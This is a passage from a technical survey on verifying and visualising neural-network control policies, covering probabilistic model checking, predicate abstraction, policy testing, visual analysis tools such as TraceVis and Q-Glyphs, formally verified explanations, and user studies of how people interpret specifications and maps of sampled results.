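Some networks return a probability for each action and choose randomly according to those probabilities. The original tool followed only the most probable action, so it would report no risk for a network that brakes with probability 0.6 and accelerates into a wall with probability 0.4. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends exact checking to such networks. It also compares this method with an analysis of the whole MDP, which gives only bounds over all policies and runs out of memory sooner.

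According to *COOL-MC* (2026), which applies the tool to bridge maintenance, the chain captures all the observable behaviour of the network in the model. Analysts can therefore use it to answer more than one question. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) removes one input at a time and recalculates the probability of survival, to find which patient data a treatment policy relies on. The input whose removal lowered survival the most was also ranked as the most important by a separate test in 93.4 per cent of states. These probabilities come from a model of intensive care, so they don't show how real patients would fare.

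Exact checking would also have been possible for the original Racetrack maps. The DSMC team computed the optimal policy exactly on Barto-big, and a network's chain is no larger than the MDP, apart from the stalled state. The reason to use sampling is that the chains for larger problems do not fit in memory.

### Proofs without listing the states

Predicate abstraction avoids listing states by grouping them. A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a state, such as "the car is in column 8 or beyond", and states for which the same predicates are true form one group. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann applied this older technique to neural policies in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their tool draws an arrow from one group to another if the network's action in at least one state of the first leads to a state in the second. If no path of arrows leads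 from the start to an unsafe group, the network is safe however long it runs.

For example, a car might start in column 0, with a wall filling column 9. In each step, the network either moves the car one column forward or leaves it where it is. The network moves the car forward in columns 0 to 5 and stops it in columns 6 and 7, but a flaw makes it move the car forward in column 8.

With the single predicate "column 9 or beyond", there are two groups, 0 to 8 and 9. The flaw creates an arrow from the first to the second, so the tool finds a possible crash. But the car can't get from column 0 to column 9 in one step, so this counterexample is false. The tool calculates that a car must be in column 8 to reach the wall in one step, and adds the predicate "column 8 or beyond". The groups are now 0 to 7, 8, and 9. No arrow leads from the first group to column 8, because the network stops in column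 7, so the car is safe despite the flaw.

In a real problem, the tool can't examine every column, so it uses an SMT solver to check whether any state in a group has the required transition. Each check involves one call to the network, whereas a method that follows whole runs needs a copy of the network in the formula for every step.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists three weaknesses of the method. It needs access to the network's weights, it needs a formal model of the environment, and users have to supply the predicates by hand. The last no longer applies, because Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, find predicates automatically by learning from false counterexamples, as in the example. When the environment would allow a crash but the network never selects the actions that lead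 to it, their tool compares the state where the network does not select the action with one where it would, and adds predicates that separate the two.

Vinzent and colleagues tried this on 27 networks for stacking blocks, sliding tiles and delivering packages, each with two layers of 16 to 64 units. Within 12 hours per network, the best version proved 14 safe, found a failure in six and left seven unresolved. The proofs took between nine seconds and almost 12 hours. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv proved none of the networks safe, although it found some of the failures faster. They left Racetrack out of the comparison because a program can simply list its states.

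These proofs treat random events as if an opponent had chosen them, so a network fails if a crash is possible at all. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) presents a tool that computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe event from the worst permitted start state. The tool finished on 16 of 32 networks within 12 hours. For one network that stacks four blocks, it put the probability between 0.37 and 0.41 in 18 seconds, and for a larger one, between 0.17 and 0.19 in about two hours.

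In ten of the 16 finished cases, the network had a failure probability of at least 95 per cent. Finding a few likely failures is enough to establish a high lower bound, but a good upper bound must account for every way of failing. For all four package-delivery networks, the tool could only place the failure probability between 0.1 and 1.

Existing probabilistic model checkers did much worse, and only one configuration finished on one network. But Vinzent and colleagues had to translate the networks into the languages of those tools, which weren't designed for neural networks. The comparison didn't include COOL-MC, which calls the network instead of translating it. COOL-MC would still have had to list the states, which Vinzent and colleagues say is infeasible for these benchmarks.

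An earlier approach, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), groups continuous states and bounds the probability of each action within a group. It covers networks that choose actions at random, but only for a fixed number of steps.

### Searching for failures

An engineer who wants to repair a network may care more about finding examples of failures than about its failure probability. Policy testing searches for these examples directly. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several methods, including random mutation of earlier tests (fuzzing), optimisation, and training a second network to find failures.

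Testers also need to decide what counts as a bug, since in some situations every policy would fail. Under one definition, a network has a bug if it solves a task but fails an easier version of it. *Gimitest* (2026) applies this definition to Cart Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole. A pole that starts closer to upright should be easier to balance, so a network has a bug if it can balance the pole from a large tilt but not from a small one. The tool found over 100 such cases in one network.

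*Learning from the Test* (2026) trains "challenger" agents to reveal where the tested network performs below the optimum. The most effective kind of challenger found an average of about 2,518 problems per environment. Many of these may be nearly the same, so the paper also divides the initial states into a grid and counts how many cells contain a problem.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) presents a testing method that uses expectations about where failures occur. By default, the method starts at the edges of the range of possible situations. In tests on three problems against four other methods, it was consistently among the fastest to find a first failure.

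These counts are not failure rates, because a targeted search will find more failures than ordinary use would, and the count also depends on how long the search runs. Finding nothing is weak evidence that there are no failures, since the search may have been poor. DSMC, by contrast, gives an unbiased estimate for a chosen start state, but it may never encounter a failure that a targeted search would find in minutes.

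### Rare failures

A crash probability of one in a million would be excellent in Racetrack, but establishing it by sampling is laborious. The formula for runs without failures, used earlier for the drone, gives the number of runs n needed to rule out a crash probability of 10⁻⁶ or higher with 95 per cent confidence:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3 million.

All 3 million runs have to be free of crashes. A test planned to allow one crash needs about 4.7 million runs. Estimating a probability near one in a million to within 10 per cent, rather than only bounding it, takes about 380 million runs at the same confidence. The fixed-sample formula with ε = 10⁻⁶ gives 1.8 trillion runs, because it ignores how small the probability is.

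One call to the network took 1 to 4 milliseconds in the DSMC team's experiments. With 30 steps per run and 1 millisecond per call, 3 million runs from one start state take 25 hours on one processor.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making failures more common in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards. The braking car crashes when four attempts in a row fail, each with probability 0.2, so the probability of a crash is 0.0016. If each attempt is simulated with a failure probability of 0.5, one run in 16 ends in a crash on average. Each crash is then given a weight of (0.2/0.5)⁴ = 0.0256, which brings the expected estimate back to 0.0256/16 = 0.0016. To get a standard error of 10 per cent of the true value, ordinary sampling needs 62,400 runs and importance sampling needs 1,500.

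The saving depends on knowing what causes the crash. Here the cause is a series of failed accelerations, which the simulator can make more likely. If a network drives perfectly except at one unusual combination of position and speed, making the road more slippery may not make that combination occur more often. A badly chosen change to the simulator can even make the estimate less reliable than ordinary sampling.

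### What the simulator leaves out

All these probabilities apply only to the model used to estimate them. In the stress test, the same network performed far worse once the road became more slippery. If engineers don't know how slippery the real road will be, an estimate with a margin of error of one percentage point could still be far off for the real car. They can repeat the analysis for several levels of slipperiness, but they can only test conditions they have thought to include.

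The model also has to supply the network's inputs. In Racetrack, these include the car's position and speed, which the simulator already tracks. A network that drives with a camera needs images, so the model must include a program that turns each state into a realistic image. The DSMC team left this to future work, along with environments in which the network can observe only part of the state. Sampling requires only one plausible image per step, which is easier than describing every possible image for a proof, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the images are.

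Writing a formal model takes effort too. MoGym, a toolbox built on DSMC, makes fuller use of the model by both training and analysing the network with it. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues argue in *PyDSMC* that requiring a formal model makes the existing tools impractical for most AI benchmarks, and that researchers therefore often judge networks by training curves alone. Their tool needs no formal model and works with any simulator that uses Gymnasium, a common programming interface for training environments.

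This makes statistical model checking available for many more networks. However, a simulator that can only be run doesn't list its states or probabilities, so a model checker can't compute the optimal policy from it. Analysts can then measure how often a network fails, but not how many of those failures a better network could have avoided.

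## How have verification and visualisation been joined so far?

Researchers have joined verification and visualisation in three ways. Some draw a model checker's results. Others use a verifier to compute an explanation of a network's decision and then draw it. The third way is to use pictures to help people decide what to verify or retrain next, although people still do most of this by hand.

One reason to combine verification with visualisation is that a model checker's output can be very hard to read. *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann et al., 2022) describes this as a particular obstacle to using formal methods in industry.

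### From a map of the track to a single run

TraceVis, released in 2020, draws the results of DSMC for a whole Racetrack track. Its developers generated runs in advance for every combination of starting position and velocity, and the analyst explores the stored results.

The *TraceVis* project page describes the available views. An analyst might use them as follows on a track with a sharp left turn (the numbers are invented):

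1. The track appears as a grid of boxes in three dimensions. For a chosen start velocity, the colour and height of each box show the crash probability from that cell. The analyst notices a group of tall boxes shortly before the turn.
2. The analyst selects one of them with the mouse. The crash probability there is 0.3.
3. Bars on the walls show where the car crashes. The height of each bar is the probability of a crash at that spot. One bar on the outside of the turn has a height of 0.27, and a few small ones share the remaining 0.03.
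4. The analyst displays the runs themselves. TraceVis groups them by the cell where they end, with successful runs in blue and crashes in orange to red.
5. The analyst picks one run from the group that ends at the tall bar and follows it step by step. The car was still accelerating three cells before the turn.

The boxes on the track show where the dangerous runs start, and the bars show where they end. The bars can also separate kinds of failure. A single bar of 0.3 would suggest that the network keeps making the same mistake, while ten bars of 0.03, which add up to the same crash probability, would suggest several different mistakes.

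If the analyst selects all start velocities at once, each wall cell gets one thinner bar per velocity. This shows whether a wall is dangerous only for cars that start fast. Another view merges the runs into arrows from cell to cell, drawn as higher arcs for more frequent moves. A space-time plot separates runs that follow similar paths but take different amounts of time to reach the goal.

None of these views shows whether the crash was avoidable. For that, the analyst still needs a comparison with the optimal policy.

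TraceVis works well for Racetrack because the state has only four numbers. A map shows the two for position, and the analyst selects the two for velocity. The quadrotor in ARCH-COMP has 12 state variables, so a map of any two would require fixing the other ten and would show only a tiny part of the quadrotor's behaviour.

The abstract of *TraceVis* describes the tool of the same name as "a first step" in combining model checking with visualisation to analyse networks. The overview of visual tools by CPEC, the research centre behind Perspicuous Computing, still describes it as a tool for the Racetrack case study. It is the only one of the four tools on that page that analyses a neural network.

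### Counterexamples that compare two runs

In Racetrack, each run succeeds or fails on its own. Other properties, called hyperproperties, concern how two or more runs relate to each other.

Horak, Coenen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results*, give the example of a circuit that should not reveal a secret. The circuit waits until it receives an input i. If the secret s is present at that moment, it outputs o₂ from then on, and otherwise o₁. Neither run is wrong on its own. But someone who sees two runs with the same i and different outputs can work out which one contained the secret. The following property rules this out:

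∀π ∀π′: □(i in π ↔ i in π′) → □(o in π ↔ o in π′)

The symbol □ means "at every step". So for any two runs π and π′, if the inputs agree at every step, the outputs must also agree at every step.

Some properties of neural networks compare the outputs for two inputs. In the fairness check with NNV3, two people who differ only in sex should get the same decision, so a counterexample is a pair of people. Robustness also compares two inputs, the original and a slightly changed one.

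Pairs of runs are tedious to compare as text. In another example, a circuit decides which of two processes may use a shared resource. A model checker found that the circuit was unfair, because when both processes request the resource at the start, process 0 always gets it first. The counterexample was 140 lines long, and each line gave the value of one variable at one step of one run.

The team's tool, HyperVis, replaces this list with five linked views: the formula, a graph of the system's states, a table of both runs, a compact timeline and a short written explanation. Filled and hollow rectangles stand for true and false, which makes patterns easier to see than columns of ones and zeros. Pointing at an item in one view highlights the related items in the others. The analyst can also step through both runs together, as in a debugger.

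HyperVis also identifies the values that contributed to the violation and fades the rest. In the example with the secret, the contributing values would be the matching inputs and the differing outputs. The explanation in words covers only the top two levels of the formula, so it may miss the cause when the formula is deeply nested.

Analysts can edit the formula and rerun the model checker within HyperVis. They can't properly edit the system, although the abstract suggests they can. That feature was only a mock-up, because the tool can't turn an edited graph back into a circuit. HyperVis is also built for circuits whose values are all true or false, so it can't analyse an ordinary neural network directly.

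### Models without a map

Many MDPs don't describe movement through space, so there is no obvious map to draw. In *PMC-VIS*, Korn, Méndez and colleagues (2023) point out that tools such as TraceVis solve problems in one field and don't transfer to others. Their tool works with any MDP that the model checker PRISM can analyse.

PMC-VIS draws the MDP as a graph, with a rectangle for each state and a circle for each action. In the earlier Racetrack example, the state with the car at (4, 7) would have nine circles, one for each acceleration. The circle for (+1, −1) would have two outgoing arrows, labelled 0.8 and 0.2. This separates the policy's choices from chance. Solid lines mark the choices PRISM found optimal for a property, and dashed lines mark the others.

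A parallel coordinates plot below the graph has one axis for each quantity, such as a probability or a cost. Each state is a line that crosses every axis at the state's value for that quantity. The user can mark a range on an axis to keep only the states within it.

Korn and colleagues demonstrate this on a model of a server system with 93,588 states. Each of its 84 initial states represents a possible setup. A user who keeps only the setups that are almost certain to complete all tasks, and then only those that use the least energy, is left with three.

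PMC-VIS starts with a graph of a few states and reveals a state's neighbours when the user asks for them. This lets it handle a model with ten million states. It responds in under a second to requests for up to five states, and within a few seconds to requests for ten. Korn and colleagues argue that users don't need to see the whole graph because they usually consider only a few decisions at a time. That is reasonable for someone choosing a server setup, but someone looking for unknown failures could easily miss a bad state because they never open it.

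The 2023 version shows choices PRISM computed, not a neural network's choices. If it also marked the network's choice in each state, an analyst could see where the network departs from the optimal policy, which TraceVis doesn't show.

The tool has since gained an editor. According to TU Dresden's *pmc-vis* page, selecting states in the graph adds visual notes to the model's code, which helps users find mistakes in the model. The page also lists a paper for the ISoLA conference in October 2026 about adding other explanation tools to PMC-VIS.

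Other tools visualise similar models. Stormvogel, a Python library, can draw a small MDP of a self-driving car that chooses between waiting and braking. *ModelWisdom* (2026) presents a toolkit for visualising and repairing models written in TLA+, a language for describing software designs.

Network verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN seem to have very few visual tools. Research on these verifiers concentrates on solving more queries in less time. For example, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for examining the effects of possible splits before choosing one, which let both verifiers solve up to 57 per cent more queries.

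Verifiers produce many results worth drawing. For example, Teuber and colleagues' counterexample regions for VerticalCAS are too numerous to read as a list, but a chart might show that most lie close to one height difference.

### Explanations with a proof

A saliency map colours each input by its influence on a network's output, often calculated from how quickly the output changes with that input. It does not prove anything about the decision. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (2026), a tutorial at a formal methods conference, describes a growing trend towards explanations that come with a guarantee.

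A small example shows the difference. Suppose that a network has three inputs, p, q and r, and brakes if

10p + 6q + 5r − 19.8

is positive. If all three inputs are 1, the score is 1.2, so the network brakes. A saliency map would rank p as the most important input because it has the largest effect on the score. But the map would not show whether small changes to several inputs at once could stop the network from braking.

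*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) explains a network's decision by finding a set of inputs that guarantees it. If these inputs stay fixed, changing the others by up to a chosen limit ε cannot alter the decision. The tool takes the inputs one at a time and uses a network verifier to check whether changing the current input, together with all those already cleared, could alter the decision. If not, it clears the input. Otherwise, the input becomes part of the explanation.

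With ε = 0.1 and the order r, q, p, this gives:

- Changing r can lower the score to 0.7. The network still brakes, so r is cleared.
- Changing r and q can lower the score to 0.1. The network still brakes, so q is cleared.
- Changing all three can lower the score to −0.9. The network no longer brakes, so p is in the explanation.

The explanation is therefore p alone. The last check also produces a counterexample in which all three inputs are 0.9 and the decision changes.

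The explanation depends on the order in which the tool tests the inputs. If the tool starts with p, changing it can lower the score only to 0.2, so the tool clears p. It then can't clear q or r, so the explanation is q and r. This explanation is also correct, and neither input can be left out, but it omits p, the input with the most influence. An input outside the explanation may therefore still affect the network's output.

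VeriX starts with the inputs that seem to matter least, because this usually gives a smaller explanation. Finding the smallest possible one would take too long for large images.

For a handwritten 2, the explanation includes some of the black background as well as the white strokes. For example, pixels on the left have to stay dark, or the digit could be a 0. Anchors, an older method that gives no proof, divides the image into segments and picks the most prominent ones. In Wu and colleagues' example, these segments contain the digit's strokes.

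They also describe how a wrong explanation could be harmful. Suppose an explanation of a skin diagnosis mentions only the marks, but patients with similar marks and different skin tones get different diagnoses. The explanation would then hide a bias in the network. With a verified explanation, this can't happen for any change within the limit ε, provided the verifier is sound.

The result depends heavily on ε. If no change within ε can alter the decision, the explanation is empty, because no input needs to stay fixed. The method also explains wrong decisions in the same way as right ones, so a proved explanation is not evidence that the decision is correct.

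### Making proved explanations faster and smaller

VeriX has to call the verifier for every pixel in an image, and a digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster version, VeriX+. It tests pixels in batches, so one check can clear many of them. It also checks the most likely alternative labels first, because if one of those checks fails, the rest are unnecessary. It chooses a better order for testing pixels by using bound propagation to estimate how much each one can affect the decision.

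These changes cut the time by 90 per cent on MNIST and the size of explanations by 38 per cent on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The team also found that the size of an explanation helps to identify wrong predictions and images unlike the training data. This makes sense if the network tends to be less confident in such cases. In the braking example, a score of 0.4 instead of 1.2 would put all three inputs in the explanation.

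*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a tool that lets the user choose which mistake to examine, because some are more dangerous than others. Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign, for example, is more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by their effect on the score for the chosen wrong label. It then finds how many of the top-ranked pixels can change at once, by up to ε, before the verifier can no longer prove that the original label wins.

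The marked pixels therefore mean the opposite of what they mean in VeriX. In the braking example, ViTaX would rank p first. Changing p alone can lower the score only to 0.2, but changing both p and q can lower it to −0.4, so ViTaX marks only p. VeriX also marked p when it started with r, so a picture with p coloured in would look the same for both methods. But VeriX proved that the network brakes if p stays fixed while q and r change, whereas ViTaX proves that it brakes if p changes while q and r stay fixed.

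Wang and colleagues compared these tools with two common methods that provide no proof. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, and Anchors looks for a part of the input that almost guarantees the decision. The team adapted both to the task. It used a fully connected network for the digits and a convolutional network for the traffic signs, with 100 correctly classified images for the main tests. The table gives averages:

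| Method | Proof | Time, digits | Pixels marked, digits | Time, signs | Pixels marked, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, adapted | no | 3 s | 44 | 5 s | 47 |
| Anchors, adapted | no | 4 s | 42 | 9 s | 75 |
| VeriX | yes | 700 s | 472 | 1,536 s | 765 |
| ViTaX | yes | 12 s | 121 | 47 s | 31 |

ViTaX was 59 times faster than VeriX on the digits and 33 times faster on the signs. It uses binary search, which takes about ten calls to the verifier for 784 pixels. The comparison leaves out VeriX+, which would have narrowed the gap.

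VeriX marked 60 per cent of the pixels in an average digit, which does little to show what the network relied on. The smaller numbers for ViTaX are harder to interpret, because the method looks for the largest set of top-ranked pixels that it can prove safe. Wang and colleagues treat a small set as a sign of a focused explanation, but they also write that a fragile network will produce a small or empty set. The 31 pixels on the traffic signs could therefore mean that the network can withstand changes to only a few of its most sensitive pixels.

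In another test, they kept the marked pixels fixed and replaced the rest with pixels from images of the dangerous alternative. On the traffic signs, the network avoided switching to that alternative in 93 per cent of trials with VeriX's pixels and 70 per cent with ViTaX's. VeriX had an advantage in this test because it marks many more pixels, so more of the image stayed fixed.

ViTaX's proof also covers only the alternative class the user named. If it proves that the network won't classify a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign, the network might still classify it as an 80 km/h sign.

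All these tools explain one decision at a time. At 47 seconds per decision, explaining every step of a 30-step run would take more than 20 minutes and produce 30 separate pictures. The sepsis study with COOL-MC came closer to explaining whole runs, but it measured how much each input matters and didn't prove that a set of inputs is enough to determine a decision.

### From the picture back to the verifier

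An analyst who sees something suspicious in a picture can turn it into a new check. Q-Glyphs, introduced in 2022, are small symbols that help people find suspicious places in Racetrack.

These networks use Q-learning and choose the acceleration with the highest predicted reward, or Q-value. A Q-Glyph shows the Q-values of all nine possible accelerations. It has eight triangles around a circle, one for each direction, and a ring in the middle for keeping the current velocity. A triangle points outwards if its value is positive and inwards if it is negative, and its length shows the value's magnitude.

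An arrow showing only the chosen action would hide much of this. If the network predicts 80 for accelerating left and 79 for accelerating right, the arrow points left, just as it would if the value for right were −100. The tool also has a simpler symbol that averages the directions, weighted by their values. But if left and right both have a value of 80 and the other values are zero, the two directions cancel out and the symbol becomes a black dot. It would also be a black dot if the network predicted a much higher value for keeping the current velocity than for any other action, whereas the Q-Glyph distinguishes these two cases.

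The analyst starts with a map of the track and selects a region known to be difficult, such as a narrow passage or a sharp corner. If the values in one state look strange, the analyst can run the network from there and see its action and Q-values at every step. The tool can also stack the symbols of several networks in the same cell to compare stages of training or training settings.

Q-values are predictions and can be badly wrong. The rewards in these experiments lay between −100 and 100, but some networks predicted values below −1,500. Q-Glyphs and TraceVis therefore complement each other. If most triangles in a cell point outwards but TraceVis shows a crash probability of 0.6, the network has probably misjudged the situation.

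Q-Glyphs can also reveal flaws that runs from the start line never reach. In the predicate abstraction example, sampled runs from column 0 would not show the flaw in column 8, but a symbol there might.

The analyst can follow up a suspicious region in several ways:

- Turn it into a property, such as "in this region, the network never accelerates towards the wall", and give it to a network verifier.
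- Use its states as start states for DSMC, to find out how often the car crashes from there.
- Start more training episodes there, and then check the retrained network.

Researchers have built only parts of this loop. The Q-Glyph tool can run the network from a suspicious state, but its developers left verification to other tools and described retraining as a use for the results. The DSMC team's method finds weak regions without a picture or a person, then retrains the network in them. HyperVis lets an analyst change a property and check it again, but only for circuits. No tool seems to let an analyst mark a region on a picture of a network's behaviour and have a network verifier check it.

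The embedding gap makes such a tool harder to build. An analyst would mark some cells and velocities, but the DSMC team's networks also take the distances to the walls and the goal as inputs. If the tool gave the verifier a separate range for each input, the ranges would allow impossible combinations, such as a car next to a wall with a measured distance of three cells. The verifier could then report counterexamples that could never occur. In Racetrack, the tool could avoid this by listing the states in the marked region. For a car with continuous positions, it would have to describe how the inputs depend on each other in a form that the verifier accepts.

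The table shows what each technique can add to such a loop:

| Task | Only verification supplies | Only visualisation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Judging many cases | a proof for every case, or an estimate with a known error | a view of thousands of results in which a person can spot a pattern |
| Investigating a failure | certainty that no failure exists in a given set | a quick impression of where failures start and end |
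| Explaining a decision | a guarantee that certain inputs are enough for the decision | a way to compare those inputs with what a person would expect |
| Finding missing requirements | nothing, since it checks only properties that someone has written | a chance to notice bad behaviour that no property covers |

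## Do such pictures help people judge a network, and when do they mislead?

Pictures can help people find and explain particular failures, according to the largest of the few user studies. None of those studies tested whether people who use pictures make better decisions about approving a network. Pictures can also mislead, often by making an estimate look more certain or complete than it is.

### An experiment with traffic

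In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025), Gros, Groß and colleagues tested a tool for a version of Racetrack with traffic. Other cars drive on the right at a constant speed, and patches of ice, sand and broken road can throw the network's car off course or slow it down. A route-finding program picks the streets, so the network only has to avoid accidents.

The tool looks for critical states, in which the car will crash within a few steps unless it or another car changes its velocity. Rings in each cell of the map show how many such states occurred there and how soon the crash would happen. For a single run, the tool draws the car's velocity, the acceleration the network chose and the position the car should have reached.

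The participants were 68 students, who received 20 euros each. Half used the tool, and the other half saw the runs as plain paths, with marks only where chance had interfered with the car's movement.

In the first part, the students had 20 minutes to sort seven situations into seven classes, such as "critical situation, unavoidable accident" or "critical situation, no accident due to luck". The group with the tool was right more often on every question but one. However, Gros and colleagues give p-values for six questions (0.08, 0.13, 0.33, 0.63, 0.81 and 1.00), and none is below the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

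The study may have been too small to detect a useful effect on a single question. With 34 people per group and about half the answers correct, a difference has to reach roughly 24 percentage points to be statistically significant. The tool group's lead on most questions is weak evidence that the tool helps. If a coin toss decided which group led on each question, the tool group would still lead on at least five of the six about 11 per cent of the time.

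In the second part, the students had 30 minutes to find one example of each class themselves and explain their choice, and two experts marked the answers. The tool group gave about 15 per cent more correct answers. Of its correct answers, 90.14 per cent also had a correct explanation, which Gros and colleagues call a 22 per cent improvement over the other group. That puts the other group at about 74 per cent, or 68 per cent if the 22 means percentage points. These differences were significant at the 99 per cent level.

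The tool may have helped more here because the students had to search for situations. Its overview and filters are useful for that, but not for classifying a situation already on the screen.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the drawing. Students without the tool had no display of velocities or accelerations, and had to work out the car's velocity from its previous step. Part of the question was whether a state was critical, and the tool coloured critical states red. A better comparison would give the students without the tool the same information in a table.

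The classes may be ambiguous. In a caption, Gros and colleagues describe one example as an unavoidable accident, but in the text they describe it as an accident caused by noise. This could be a slip, or both descriptions could be true.

Students recruited on a campus also differ from certifiers, who have more experience and more at stake. The questions were about single situations, not about whether the network was safe enough to use. Finally, the tool drew recorded runs rather than model-checking results, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence for tools like TraceVis. Gros and colleagues leave adding model-checking results to future work.

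### Studies without a comparison group

Groß, Klauck and colleagues, in *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, tested Q-Glyphs, the symbols that show a network's predicted reward for each acceleration. They recruited 20 people who already knew about MDPs and how to train networks. After one to two hours with the tool, the scores were good:

- 84 per cent on multiple-choice questions about single networks, such as where a network is weak or undecided
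- 80 per cent on identifying which of several given regions had become worse with more training
- 95 per cent on finding such regions without suggestions.

People may have done better without suggestions because they could pick the most obvious regions. The 95 per cent means that nearly all the regions they reported were bad, but not that they found every bad region, and a certifier has to worry about any they missed. The search task in the traffic experiment has the same limitation, since the students needed to find only one example of each class.

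In another task, users had to choose the best of nine discount factors, which determine how quickly future rewards lose value during training. Groß and colleagues consider 0.95 and 0.99 good choices. In their own analysis of one map, every value below 0.95 or above 0.99 seemed to give bad behaviour in most regions. Most users (81 per cent) picked 0.95 or 0.99.

The paper describes no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the same people would have done as well with a list of crash probabilities. When asked which symbol they preferred, 55 per cent of participants chose the simplest, which shows only the network's chosen action. The 30 per cent who preferred Q-Glyphs were mostly the more experienced users.

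Horak and colleagues tested HyperVis, their tool for comparing runs of a circuit, with six people who knew model checking well. In video calls of about an hour, the participants thought aloud while analysing three counterexamples. The first came from a mistake in the system and the second from a mistake in the formula. The third had 50 variables over 29 time steps. All six identified the problem in all three counterexamples.

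Six successes out of six is a small sample. The formula for runs without failures gives a lower bound of 61 per cent on the true success rate, at 95 per cent confidence. Nobody worked from the usual text listing, so the sessions can't show how much time the tool saves or how many mistakes it prevents. The participants also valued the graph of the system's states, but the third example, where they probably needed the most help, had no graph because the system was too large.

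TraceVis doesn't seem to have had a user study. Its project page claims the views help users quickly discover dangerous configurations, but it mentions no test of this.

### Reading a specification is hard too

Verification also depends on human judgement, because someone has to read the specification and decide whether it is the right one. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers claiming that people can easily interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested this claim on anyone but the authors.

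They then tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for rules about how quantities change over time. For example, G[0,10](distance > 2) means that the distance stays above 2 from time 0 to time 10.

Each participant saw 30 games of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team's movements. For each game, they had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some of those plans could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

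The average score was 45 per cent. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

The participants accepted specifications too readily. They usually judged the valid ones correctly but usually misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they find one winning plan instead of considering every plan.

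Some participants saw a formula, and others saw indented English text or a decision tree, depending on the question. The format made no significant difference to the scores, although people preferred the text. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Training may not solve this quickly. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried training people through active learning, a standard teaching method. The average score was 65 per cent, and people who had the training, with or without feedback, didn't do significantly better than those who hadn't.

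People also make mistakes when they write specifications. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people use linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language, in three rounds with students (90, 57 and 11 people) and one with 29 researchers. Participants made the most errors when translating English into LTL, and the researchers made similar errors to the students.

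Suppose an engineer wants a car to brake during or after every skid. In LTL, F means "now or at some later step" and G means "at every step from now on". The engineer might write

F(skid) → F(brake).

But a car that brakes once before its first skid, and never again, satisfies this formula. The correct version is

G(skid → F(brake)).

A verifier could prove the first formula for a car that never brakes after a skid.

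These studies don't compare pictures with formal specifications on the same task, so they don't show that pictures are better. A program could in principle have answered the question in the capture-the-flag test, because winning had a precise definition. Engineers can leave such questions to a verifier and keep the property that people must judge as short as possible.

Pictures might help with that judgement. Siu and colleagues propose showing people a specification together with example runs. They also propose asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a single one is, to counter the tendency to accept a specification. Neither idea has been tested yet.

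### Sampling error on a map

Each cell in a map of crash probabilities is a separate estimate with its own error, although the map looks like one measurement of the whole track. Barto-big, one of the tracks in the DSMC experiments, has 30 × 33 = 990 cells, including walls. With the usual settings, each estimate is within 0.01 of the true probability with 95 per cent confidence. Each cell therefore has up to a 5 per cent chance of a larger error, so about 50 of the 990 could be off by more than 0.01.

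To be 95 per cent confident in all the cells at once, we can divide the permitted 5 per cent equally among them. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. The fixed-sample bound then requires

n ≥ ln(2 × 990/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 52,933

runs per cell, instead of 18,445. The whole map needs 52.4 million runs instead of 18.3 million.

The fixed-sample bound is cautious. With 18,445 runs per cell, about seven cells would be off by more than 0.01, even if every crash probability were 0.5, which is the worst case. A tool that stops as soon as it reaches 95 per cent confidence could have closer to 50 such cells. But most people wouldn't notice an error of 0.02 on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

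Sampling error matters more when a map uses few runs and the analyst looks for the worst cells. Suppose the true crash probability is 0.1 in all 990 cells, and the tool runs the network 100 times from each. About two cells will show a crash rate of 0.2 or more by chance, and the analyst may spend hours looking for a weakness that doesn't exist.

The remedy is to check suspicious cells with new runs. The old runs can't count towards this check, because the analyst used their results to choose the cells. Checking ten cells with joint confidence of 95 per cent takes about 30,000 new runs per cell, or 300,000 in total. That is far fewer than a precise map of the whole track would need, but the check won't find bad cells that the rough map missed. The map can also show uncertainty, for example with paler colours where the margin of error is wide.

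### Colours that hide differences

A colour scale has to fit all the values into a limited range, and this can hide the ones that matter. The Q-Glyph tool normally draws every predicted reward below −100 as if it were −100, so an impossible prediction, such as −1,500, looks the same as −100.

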